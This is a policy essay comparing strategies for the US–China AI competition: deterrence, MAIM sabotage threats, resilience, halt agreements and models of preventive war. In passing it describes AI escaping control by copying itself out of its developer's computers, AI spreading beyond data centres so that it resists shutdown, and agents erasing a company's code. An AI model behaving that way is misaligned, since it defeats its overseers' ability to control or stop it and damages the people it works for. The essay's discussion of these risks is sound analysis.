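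The proposals also deter in different ways. Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces the attacker that the consequences will outweigh any gain. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from success, puts the chance of success at *p*, and expects to suffer a loss *C*. The attack looks worthwhile when *pG* is greater than *C*. Denial lowers *p*, for example through networks that repair their own flaws, while punishment raises *C*, for example through a hidden program that could shut down the attacker's ports. If deterrence fails, denial still limits the damage, but punishment does much less. Punishment also deters only if the attacker believes that the victim could identify the culprit and would dare to retaliate.

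### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" a first strike if it can absorb the strike and still respond. Missile submarines gave both superpowers such a force during the Cold War. Neither side could disarm the other by shooting first, so neither had to fire at the first warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes a strategy for AI that draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

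Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race for AGI, which governments would run because they expect the first state to reach it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays commissioned jointly with the University of Pennsylvania, had already included a debate about whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be the most dangerous one. Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on that period. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards. They offer no plan for winning the race and do not want to slow it.

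The strategy is to make the American AI sector more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they change. Resilience could mean spare data centres in several regions, protected power supplies and backup copies of important models. Both measures deter mainly by denial. A state considering a preventive attack on American data centres would expect the industry to recover, and a state with a new AI-enabled weapon would expect American forces to counter it before the state had gained much from it.

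Rideout applies to several kinds of jump, including a rival unexpectedly taking the lead, which domestic testing is worst at detecting. Officials do not need to know who is ahead, but the country's counters must arrive before a rival's advantage becomes decisive. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, objects that advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, in which case resilience might only postpone defeat while the gap widened.

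Mitre's point about military adoption is a partial reply. An AI system may design a better missile in a week, but the attacker still has to build thousands of them, train crews and learn how to use them in battle. The defender can use the time this takes. The reply is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an AI system that finds a flaw and writes the code to exploit it has already made most of the weapon.

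### Defending first in cyberspace

Richard Danzig, who was secretary of the navy under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board, focuses on this problem in his 2025 cybersecurity paper, subtitled *The Fierce Urgency of Now*. AI automates both the repair of software and attacks on it, and experts disagree about which side will benefit more. Danzig thinks it matters more which side uses AI first. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he calls the first-mover advantage "significant but perishable".

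Suppose the control software of hundreds of power stations has the same flaw. If the owners' AI finds it first and they install the repair, an attacker who finds it a month later gains nothing. If the attacker's AI finds it first, the owners may not discover it until after a blackout. The advantage of finding flaws first is temporary, because the slower side eventually gets similar tools and new software brings new flaws. Danzig therefore expects a continuing contest, with AI as a new form of armament.

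He would have the United States use the head start first to defend its own systems, which is denial. It would also embed exploits in an opponent's systems to make the opponent hesitate to attack by any means, including through software. This second measure, punishment, is aimed at any state that could do serious harm to the United States, whether or not that state is close to AGI.

The argument has become more urgent as AI has eased a shortage of skilled people. Most publicly known cyber operations have achieved less than strategists expected. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies the scarcity of human experts as the main constraint on strategic results so far and expects AI to relieve it. An attack on one utility may need a few specialists who learn its equipment. An attack on a whole country's power, ports and telephones would need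 many such teams at once, and copies of an AI system could supply that labour.

Later events also give a rough idea of how long the advantage lasts. If Chinese organisations widely deploy an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, as the Institute for Progress thought possible, American defenders will have had about eight months since the model appeared in April. That is enough time for a cloud company to fix a lot, but not for a water utility that replaces its control equipment every fifteen years.

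The defensive half of Danzig's programme is the stronger one. An owner who repairs a flaw benefits even if no attack comes, and does not need to convince anyone of anything. Embedded exploits lose their value when the opponent finds them, and the opponent will be using AI to look. They are also hard to use as a deterrent, because a punishment deters only if the opponent knows about it, yet revealing the exploit lets the opponent remove it. A government can hint that it has access without saying where, but the opponent may think the government is bluffing or preparing to attack.

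Unlike Frelinger and Mueller, Danzig doubts that AGI is a useful thing to plan around. He expects AI to be "spiky", advancing quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and he expects its effects to depend on how well institutions absorb it. He compares waiting for AGI with the early nuclear age, when some planners thought the bomb had made strong conventional forces unnecessary but later found they needed them for smaller conflicts. Many of the changes he asks for are institutional: senior officials with deep knowledge of AI, officers with a working knowledge of it, and closer relations with AI companies. Advocates of shaping measures want much the same people and relationships.

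### The Pentagon's emphasis on speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shares Danzig's impatience, although his January 2026 AI strategy for the Pentagon covers far more than cyber operations. He wants the department to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He launched seven "pace-setting" projects, each with a single responsible leader and a short timetable. In one, Swarm Forge, combat units and technologists try out new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces. Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn technical intelligence about an adversary's equipment into weapons within hours rather than years. Hegseth considers moving too slowly riskier than using AI that does not always behave as its makers intended.

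This strategy gives the armed forces tools and practice, and would deter a hostile military by denying it an easy victory. Open Arsenal comes closest to a counter-capability for sudden jumps, because it would shorten the time needed to prepare a response and would not require planners to predict the threat. The rest of the strategy assumes, as Mitre does, that adopting an invention well matters more than making it first.

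The Pentagon's target of adopting new models within 30 days of public release is limited preparation for a jump in capability, because a foreign military may also be able to get a model once it is released, openly or through intermediaries. Fast adoption can stop the Pentagon from falling behind but does not give it a head start. Troops may also come to depend on many generations of models before the department has a common way of judging them, since the assessment framework required by section 1533 of the 2026 defence act is not due until June 2027. An enemy who found a way to mislead one of those models could exploit that dependence.

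The strategy also strained the Pentagon's relationship with AI companies, a relationship Danzig wanted to improve. Hegseth told officials to write contracts that permit any lawful use of the AI they buy. Two months later, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had good reasons to want control over tools its forces depend on, but the dispute put its access to a leading developer at risk.

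### Threatening the rival's project

Everything so far assumes that the United States can deal with a rival's new capability after it exists. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang doubt that this would work against superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In March 2025 they proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

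1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it could overpower its rivals and perhaps neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. Those rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", the extreme form of automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do all the research themselves. The people in charge might also lose control of the result, so even allies would have reason to fear it.
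4. Rivals can interrupt the process. Frontier AI needs vast data centres that produce too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.
5. Capable states will therefore threaten sabotage when they feel sufficiently endangered, whether or not anyone has adopted MAIM as a policy.

Under MAIM, states would try to make these threats orderly by discussing which activities they considered intolerable and building a ladder of responses, so that covert disruption could come before a larger attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the upper end of the ladder as cyberattacks on foreign data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. A government that adopted MAIM would spend money on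 espionage against AI laboratories, tools for disrupting them, and eventually verification technology to supplement both. MAIM targets any state that makes a bid for dominance, and Beijing or Moscow could easily see the United States as that state.

MAIM works mostly by denial, though it sounds like punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja say it does not depend on retaliation. A state disrupts a rival's project when the project seems about to become an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

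MAIM and Rideout conflict over how far governments should protect AI projects from attack. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI sector to withstand attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could regard as a drastic escalation, because MAIM needs the projects to remain vulnerable. They warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Spare data centres could therefore ease a government's fear of attack while making its rivals more afraid that they can't disrupt its projects. A government can repair hospital networks under either strategy, but it has to choose between securing its frontier data centres against sabotage and leaving them vulnerable.

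### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM at RAND soon after it appeared. One of their objections is that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up to avoid sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged, so the threat may give it little reason to stop.

The earlier calculation makes this more exact. Suppose a government values success at 100 and must spend 10 on the project. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the project still has a 20 percent chance of success, worth 20, so the government expects to gain 10 by going ahead. If sabotage works 95 percent of the time, the government expects to lose 5. Denial alone can therefore deter, but the sabotage has to be extremely reliable when the prize is large, and a government that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence may value success at far more than 100.

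Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers. The first is that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. If the threat of sabotage applies to the riskiest methods, particularly a recursion, a state may choose safer ones. This is their better answer, because a government that can pursue AI by a slower route has something to lose by provoking sabotage. The second is that the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. That is true, but the protection would also make sabotage less likely to work. In the example, raising the project's cost from 10 to 21 would make it unprofitable if sabotage still succeeded 80 percent of the time. But if the extra spending cut that rate to 50 percent, the expected gain would rise to 29.

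Critics also say that MAIM has no clear trigger. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, tests the scheme against the usual conditions for deterrence. The deterring state must communicate a red line clearly and credibly threaten to penalize anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet these conditions.

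Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" would be too vague a red line and propose a recursion instead. But a laboratory can hand over its research to AI systems gradually, and a foreign government would struggle to tell when the work no longer depended on human researchers. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compares the American and Chinese paths by their current technology, national ambition and infrastructure. Satellites can track the building of infrastructure, but none of these measures would show when a recursion had begun. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) bases its case against MAIM mainly on this difficulty. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

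Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that transparency measures could support earlier red lines if necessary. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid.

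The example is weaker than it looks. If Sulmeyer is right that a shortage of experts has limited cyber operations, the grid may have survived partly because few attackers could have caused lasting, widespread damage. A threat that seemed to work then might fail once AI removed the shortage. The cyber threat is also meant to prevent an attack, which any government would recognise as hostile, whereas MAIM is meant to stop research inside a rival's own borders that the rival may sincerely regard as commercial or defensive.

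That difference also affects whether anyone would believe the threat. A leader who struck a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk war now to avoid an uncertain danger later. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as resting on threats of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to an attack on a project that was nowhere near superintelligence, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

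Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it is a bid for total dominance that deserves that description, and that norms will change as governments understand the stakes. They also say that most of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence, because frightened states would have poor information and strong reasons to attack early with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger of a mistaken strike, but it does not show that the threat would be credible. Norms could change as they expect, but a government that wants to deter a recursion in the next few years has to work with current norms.

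Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts AI sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where retaliation is reliable and victims can usually tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that pre-emption requires neither. But Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney also doubt the first step of the argument, because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI and a lead of that size may not let either dominate the other. If they are right, the threatened state has a much weaker reason to start a war over a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think automating AI research could turn those few months into an enormous lead, so the dispute depends on how fast automated research would improve AI.

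### Countering something nobody has seen

MAIM at least does not require knowing what weapons a superintelligence would invent. Strategies that plan to defeat a rival's weapons face the objection that nobody can design a counter to an unknown capability. A military could spend years on defences against AI-controlled drone swarms and then lose its satellites to an attack no planner had imagined.

Danzig met a version of this argument in the 1990s, when he was under secretary of the navy and wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. He told ChinaTalk that some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg helped him persuade them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. Danzig thinks defence officials make the same mistake with AI when they postpone preparations until the technology has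 matured. He wants them to plan in months and years, a span between the daily demands of readiness and the distant future, where the Pentagon tends to place new technology.

The story is a good reason to counter threats that are already visible, such as automated attacks on software. Countermeasures to specific threats help less with a true surprise, just as an anthrax vaccine does nothing against smallpox. To prepare for surprises, planners have to focus on effects instead of causes. A commander who has practised fighting without satellites can use that practice whether they were disabled by a missile, a computer virus or something new. Such preparation overlaps heavily with resilience, and it cannot protect against every effect.

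The other possibility is to build an organisation that can develop counters quickly after the first sign of a threat. This fits Rideout's emphasis on adversary capabilities that keep changing, but it depends on someone noticing that sign. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that a government that cannot reliably tell when a rival is approaching AGI has little reason to trust its ability to spot dangerous applications early. Early detection is plausible for physical weapons, because armies have to test them, build them in quantity and train with them, usually where satellites can see them. An AI-written cyberweapon may stay on the attacker's computers until its first use. A rapid-response organisation would therefore be most valuable against new drones and missiles, and governments would have to rely more on standing defences against cyberattacks.

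### Better versions of what they already have

Even an official who knew which counters to buy might not be able to get a large department to buy them. Danzig recalls that his law firm saw the first IBM personal computers as excellent word processors. He sees armed forces doing the same thing when they use AI to help a pilot, an analyst or a targeting system. Those uses are worth having, but they don't change what the organisation does.

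Teddy Collins helped write President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. He told Danzig in the ChinaTalk interview that, while he was working on it, officials across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would agree that AI was a very big deal and then describe some well-defined process that it might make 30 percent faster within 18 months. Officials who think this way could spend a large counter-AI budget on making existing defences slightly faster.

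Danzig blames the structure of the department. He compares bureaucracies with AI models, whose weights determine how much each input affects the result. The army gives weight to land warfare and the navy to sea warfare, but no separate service gives weight to cyber operations, so they tend to lose out in budgets and promotions. Competition corrects this kind of problem among companies because a start-up can drive an old firm out of business, but the military services have no new rivals that could replace them.

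He would rely on determined civilian leaders working with open-minded officers. Civilians can move money between services, which the officers who run those services cannot. They can also choose generals and admirals who understand AI, so that ambitious junior officers learn it too. In July 2025 he did not see this coalition forming. The January strategy has since supplied some of the civilian pressure, and its projects with named leaders and short deadlines are a sensible way to avoid slow committees. But these projects could still produce faster versions of familiar weapons, since short deadlines favor what a team already knows how to deliver.

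The same difficulty affects any new agency created to develop counters. *Analytical Evaluation Report* points out that defence bureaucracies often add layers of coordination, compete with their neighbours and slow down the decisions they were supposed to speed up. Shaping bodies can fail in these ways too, but they have less equipment and fewer established careers to defend. Danzig thinks Congress can do little to steer the outcome, though it can speed it up or slow it down. If he is right, the steering committee in section 1535 needs a powerful civilian patron more than a better reporting requirement.

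## The case for restraint and resilience

Much of the planning for shaping measures and counter-capabilities prepares for a moment when one state's AI pulls decisively ahead. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, doubts that this moment will come. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with some skills arriving long before others. He thinks so many causes interact in biology or strategy that much greater intelligence may bring only modest gains. Even large gains would take years to turn into power, because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products.

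If Mazarr is right, no state will be able to impose its will on all the others, and no state will face a last chance to stop a rival from doing so. The danger would instead come from a growing number of separate harms, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, criminals attacking a water system, or a model doing damage that nobody ordered. Mazarr thinks some of these could be very serious. But few would come from another great power, so the ability to sabotage Chinese data centres would prevent few of them.

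### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate other countries. Better intelligence would show how far Chinese projects had progressed, who was behind an attack, and which abilities were advancing fastest. The United States would also keep investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

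The strategy centres on resilience. Part of this is protecting the AI industry by hiding, dispersing and hardening its sites and adding spare capacity. The rest is protecting society through stronger cybersecurity, better protection for infrastructure, disaster recovery, and practice at operating when systems have partly failed. Mazarr asks states to refrain from attacking AI projects, but does not ask them to slow AI development.

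He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his account, nuclear peace depended on each side's secure second strike, its ability to survive an attack and retaliate, rather than on constant threats to strike first. The same ability inspired Rideout. A country that could withstand an AI-enabled attack and still retaliate would likewise give an attacker little hope of getting away with it.

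Most of Mazarr's resilience programme, however, would only limit the damage from an attack, which is deterrence by denial. Retaliation would have to come from other forces, including nuclear ones. Those forces would deter a rival as long as its AI could not neutralise them, so the analogy depends on Mazarr's forecast that AI will not make a leap large enough to do so.

A protected data centre also differs from a missile submarine in that it can make its owner stronger in peacetime. A submarine carries the same missiles after a year at sea, but a data centre left undisturbed for a year may have produced several better models. During the Cold War, each side could tolerate the other's hidden submarines because they did not endanger its own. A rival's invulnerable AI project might eventually endanger them. Mazarr's answer is continued investment, which should keep the two countries roughly equal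 but also commits both to continuing the race.

### Normal accidents

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, bases a different argument for resilience on the damage accidents cause. He starts from Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some technological systems will have serious accidents whatever safety devices they contain. These systems are complex, so faults combine in ways their designers did not foresee. One fault might start a fire while another silences the alarm. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that processes move fast and leave little time or spare capacity to understand an error before it spreads.

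Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that already have both properties. The agents act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, so Jackson expects accidents to become normal. Most have done fairly little damage so far, as when agents erased a company's code. But errors can spread widely through connected systems even without AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, at an estimated cost of about $13 billion.

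Jackson sets out four scenarios in which AI brings large benefits but does different amounts of harm through accidents, misuse and social disruption. The harm is small in the first scenario, cancels out most of the benefits in the second, slightly exceeds them in the third and greatly exceeds them in the fourth. He then compares the first country to get advanced AI with a runner-up that gets it later but suffers 5 percent less harm because it is more resilient.

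Let *b* be the yearly benefit, *c* the leader's yearly cost and *T* its head start in years. After *t* years, the leader has accumulated a net benefit of (*b* − *c*)*t*, and the runner-up (*b* − 0.95*c*)(*t* − *T*). When benefits exceed costs, the runner-up catches up at *t* = *T*(*b* − 0.95*c*)/(0.05*c*). Jackson gives no amounts, so the table uses invented ones, including a yearly benefit of 100 and a two-year head start.

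| Scenario | Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly net | Runner-up's yearly net | When the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant net benefit | 20 | +80 | +81 | After 162 years |
| 2. Small net benefit | 95 | +5 | +9.75 | After about 4 years |
| 3. Small net cost | 102 | −2 | +3.1 | From the start |
| 4. Significant net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | From the start, though both lose |

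A small advantage in resilience therefore matters a lot when accidents almost cancel the benefits of AI, but hardly at all when accidents do little damage. The calculation also leaves out accidents that spread from the leader to the runner-up before the runner-up has any AI of its own. Jackson acknowledges that these would leave the runner-up with losses to make up.

Resilience may also reduce the benefits of AI. Following Perrow, Jackson suggests loosening the connections between systems and adding slack, but he accepts that some of the most valuable uses of AI depend on speed and tight connections. If the runner-up's precautions in the second scenario cut its benefits by 5 percent as well as its costs, its yearly net benefit would fall to 4.75 and it would never catch up. The most attractive fallbacks are therefore those that barely reduce speed, such as manual controls that staff still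 know how to use.

Jackson proposes measures for everyone from individuals to national governments. A company could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that it does not repeat one mistake thousands of times. A data centre operator could develop ways to isolate one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down the whole site. State officials could check in advance whether they have the authority to cut power to a data centre whose AI is disrupting the local grid.

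Most of these measures work even if nobody knows who caused an incident, which is a major advantage over retaliation. But a careful company can still suffer when a careless supplier fails, so it may decide its own precautions are not worth the money. Jackson thinks groups of businesses or governments would have to coordinate the effort.

Jackson sets aside extreme cases, such as the leader using its head start to prevent everyone else from using advanced AI, in which case the runner-up would never benefit from its resilience. He presents his strategy, which is for the years after the race, as a companion to Rideout, which prepares for the race itself.

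### Adoption over decades

Jackson's idea of a long competition builds on the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint towards AGI when they should be preparing for an "AI diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of a technology through an economy. The introduction to an interview with him, reposted in *China vs. USA* (2026), describes diffusion as a decades-long process that will decide the contest between China and the United States.

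The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes a point about the military similar to Mitre's about adoption. It argues that armed forces need models that are tested, certified and built into their equipment, and that American certification can take more than a year. Its proposals include arms control agreements like those of the Cold War, with narrow controls on dangerous uses.

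Analysts agree less about who leads the marathon. The Cipher Brief argues that China probably does, citing a Chinese chatbot with more than 100 million daily users and China's 54 percent share of the world's industrial robot installations. But Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China's weakness at diffusion left it far from a science and technology superpower. That testimony is three years old and may be out of date, but the user and robot figures do not measure how much ordinary firms have gained from AI. Governments that see the competition as a marathon could still fear losing it.

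Some evidence suggests that China's leaders do not expect a sudden defeat. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Brookings testimony to a House committee, says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. An article in War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that Beijing regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that calls for extreme measures. This strengthens the case for Mazarr's pledge, which needs a partner that is not preparing for a last-minute attack. But public policy is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if an American company announced that its AI had taken over its own research.

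Faster diffusion would also expose more of the economy to accidents. Jackson criticises Ding for planning how to spread AI without planning how to compete amid the risks this would create. A government that followed both would have to promote AI in power companies while paying those companies to stay able to operate without it.

### An off switch

Researchers at MIRI want governments to restrain AI development itself. They expect superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control, probably causing human extinction, and they do not think defensive technology will always be enough. Mazarr's programme would leave this danger largely in place, because both countries would keep developing AI.

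MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recognises that governments are not ready to halt dangerous AI activity. It recommends that they build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to do so worldwide if they later decide to. Officials would first use it in an emergency, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers. They could then impose a pause of months or years, followed if necessary by a moratorium that might last decades. One country could start with a domestic version.

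The agenda leaves important design questions open, including whether an American president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, who should have the authority to give the order, and how many false alarms would be acceptable. It suggests war games to help answer them. These exercises would be useful even to governments that never want a moratorium, because an emergency shutdown would raise the same problems of authority.

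Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a detailed version of the halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
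- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- States would ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement impossible to verify.

The chip limit makes secret training slow. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half that speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. They could reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so small violations would be much easier to hide than large ones.

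The agreement would cap training at about a quarter of the computing that DeepSeek's R1 took, which is a low ceiling. People could keep using existing AI, but Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice future benefits, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They would also let the coalition disrupt superintelligence projects if other pressure fails. Their plan therefore keeps some of MAIM's coercion but puts it under an agreement that the great powers would have accepted.

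### If the jump came quickly

Mazarr's strategy would fare worst if progress turned out to be fast. A state that kept its pledge would have given up sabotage just as a rival approached dominance, and it might have only begun to strengthen its grid and hospitals. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change how governments behave. He replies that the strategy has "shock absorbers", because rivals that know more about each other, are roughly equal and can survive an attack have less reason to panic. This is a good answer to a false alarm, but it is less convincing for real runaway progress, which could quickly destroy the rough equality he relies on.

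In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Eric Drexler challenges the forecast of gradual change. He expects AI to make it much faster to design, build and deploy complex systems, so the manufacturing delays on which Mazarr relies could shrink. Military forces might change within years, or perhaps months, instead of decades. But Drexler also thinks rivals have a reason to cooperate, because nobody can be confident of winning such a race. He would continue present policies while planning a switch to defensive systems that both sides could verify. The plan assumes that AI would help build the defences and verification tools fast enough, and that rivals would agree to use it that way during an alarming change.

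MIRI's researchers see a possible fast jump in AI capability as a reason to stop early, but such a jump could also defeat their plan. Scher and colleagues warn that rapid feedback loops in AI research could make monitoring impossible. The plan's ceiling of 10^24 training operations would also offer less protection the longer negotiations lasted, because better algorithms would make a model trained at that limit more capable each year.

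Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, include a plan for leaders who act only after substantial harm has occurred. Shutting down an AI that is confined to data centres is fairly simple. If it has spread to personal computers, stopping it may be impossible, and they suggest researching methods such as switching off parts of the electricity grid. A country could consider that only if its hospitals and water systems could manage without power, so its ability to shut down an AI might depend on its resilience.

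### Checking promises and hiding data centres

A pledge not to attack is hard to verify, since spying on a rival's AI project can also be preparation for sabotage. Mazarr's own strategy makes this worse by calling for much better intelligence on Chinese projects. According to a study publicised by RAND, the race for AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country rushes ahead for fear that the other will gain a decisive edge. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, but he regards them as a starting point for further confidence-building. Resilience would still offer some protection if the other side broke its word.

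Limits on computing are easier to check because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. Barnett and colleagues find no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but there are no working prototypes yet of chips that report their own location or restrict how people use them. Most of the plans for a halt that they examined depend on some technology at this early stage. Barnett and colleagues suggest a moratorium on making new AI chips as a simpler alternative, since rivals could independently check whether the factories had stopped, although it would not affect chips that already exist.

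Concealing data centres would make all of this harder. Barnett and colleagues want to concentrate AI chips in a few declared sites so that inspectors can watch them, whereas Mazarr wants to hide and disperse parts of the AI industry so that it can survive a first strike. A rival that found an undeclared American data centre could reasonably suspect a secret project or preparation for war, especially if Washington had promised transparency.

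Mazarr would offset these suspicions with public assurances, formal commitments and visible restraint in using new AI capabilities. These measures would be more believable if governments dispersed data centres openly and relied on backup power, spare equipment and cyber defence for extra protection. Knowing the locations would make it easier for rivals to attack the sites, but also to inspect them. Protecting hospitals and water systems would cause much less alarm, because it doesn't advance a country's AI.

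## Whether a fast buildup would provoke rivals

Some preparations set off a security dilemma more easily than others. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones, and on whether offense or defense has the advantage.

One is whether defence has the advantage over offence. If attacking is easier, a state can protect itself only by being able to attack, and it gains by striking first. The other is whether rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening anyone. Together the two variables give four situations:

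| | Rivals can tell defence from offence | Rivals cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Safest: states can protect themselves and show that they want no more | Rivals may still arm, but seldom urgently |
| Offence has the advantage | Aggressors give themselves away, but protection is expensive | Most dangerous: every buildup looks aggressive, and striking first pays |

AI does badly on the second variable. A model that finds a flaw in hospital software can help one hospital repair it, but it also gives its user a way into every hospital that hasn't made the repair. In RAND's essay collection with the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps writes that governments can count missiles but cannot see the data, code and private computing clusters behind a rival's AI. Private companies also lead much of the work, so a step that looks like national policy may be a commercial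 decision.

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military versions are nearly identical and inspections thorough enough to check a limit would reveal military and industrial secrets. They therefore propose that governments make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI as such. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members put verifiable watermarks in military systems or run them on distinct hardware. This could work for drones and command systems, but it would do much less for a frontier model that a company sells to both hospitals and air forces.

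The first variable is less clear. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also contributed to the collection, guesses that AI will favour the defence in ground war, because better surveillance and targeting hurt attackers as they cross open ground. In cyberspace, commanders may fear that an enemy is already inside their systems and lose confidence in any complicated operation. That would make both sides more cautious. But if only one side could find every intruder in its own networks and disable the enemy's networks, it could gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

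### When waiting looks worse than fighting

In his better-known 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states fight when war harms both sides and a bargain would avoid that harm. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A simple two-period model shows when this problem leads to a preventive attack.

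Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a prize worth 1 in each period. In each period, the rising state proposes how to divide it, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability *p* now and *q* in the next period, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2(1 − *p*) − *c*, because victory brings it the prize in both periods.
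2. If it waits, the rising state will later offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting. That is 1 − *q* − *c*, or nothing if the figure is negative.
3. The most the rising state can offer today is the whole of today's prize. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + max(0, 1 − *q* − *c*).
4. The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, so that attacking is worth 1.2 to the declining state. If an AI breakthrough will raise the rising state's chance of winning to 0.9, waiting is worth at most 1.0, even if the rising state hands over everything it has today to prevent war. The declining state therefore attacks. If the chance will rise only to 0.5, waiting can be worth 1.3, so the two states can make a deal. With these figures, the declining state attacks if the chance will rise above 0.6.

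The danger therefore depends on how far power shifts before the two states can strike a new bargain. This is the best reason to fear a sudden capability jump more than a gradual rise. The rising state may sincerely promise to be generous, but its rival cannot enforce that promise once the rising state is much stronger.

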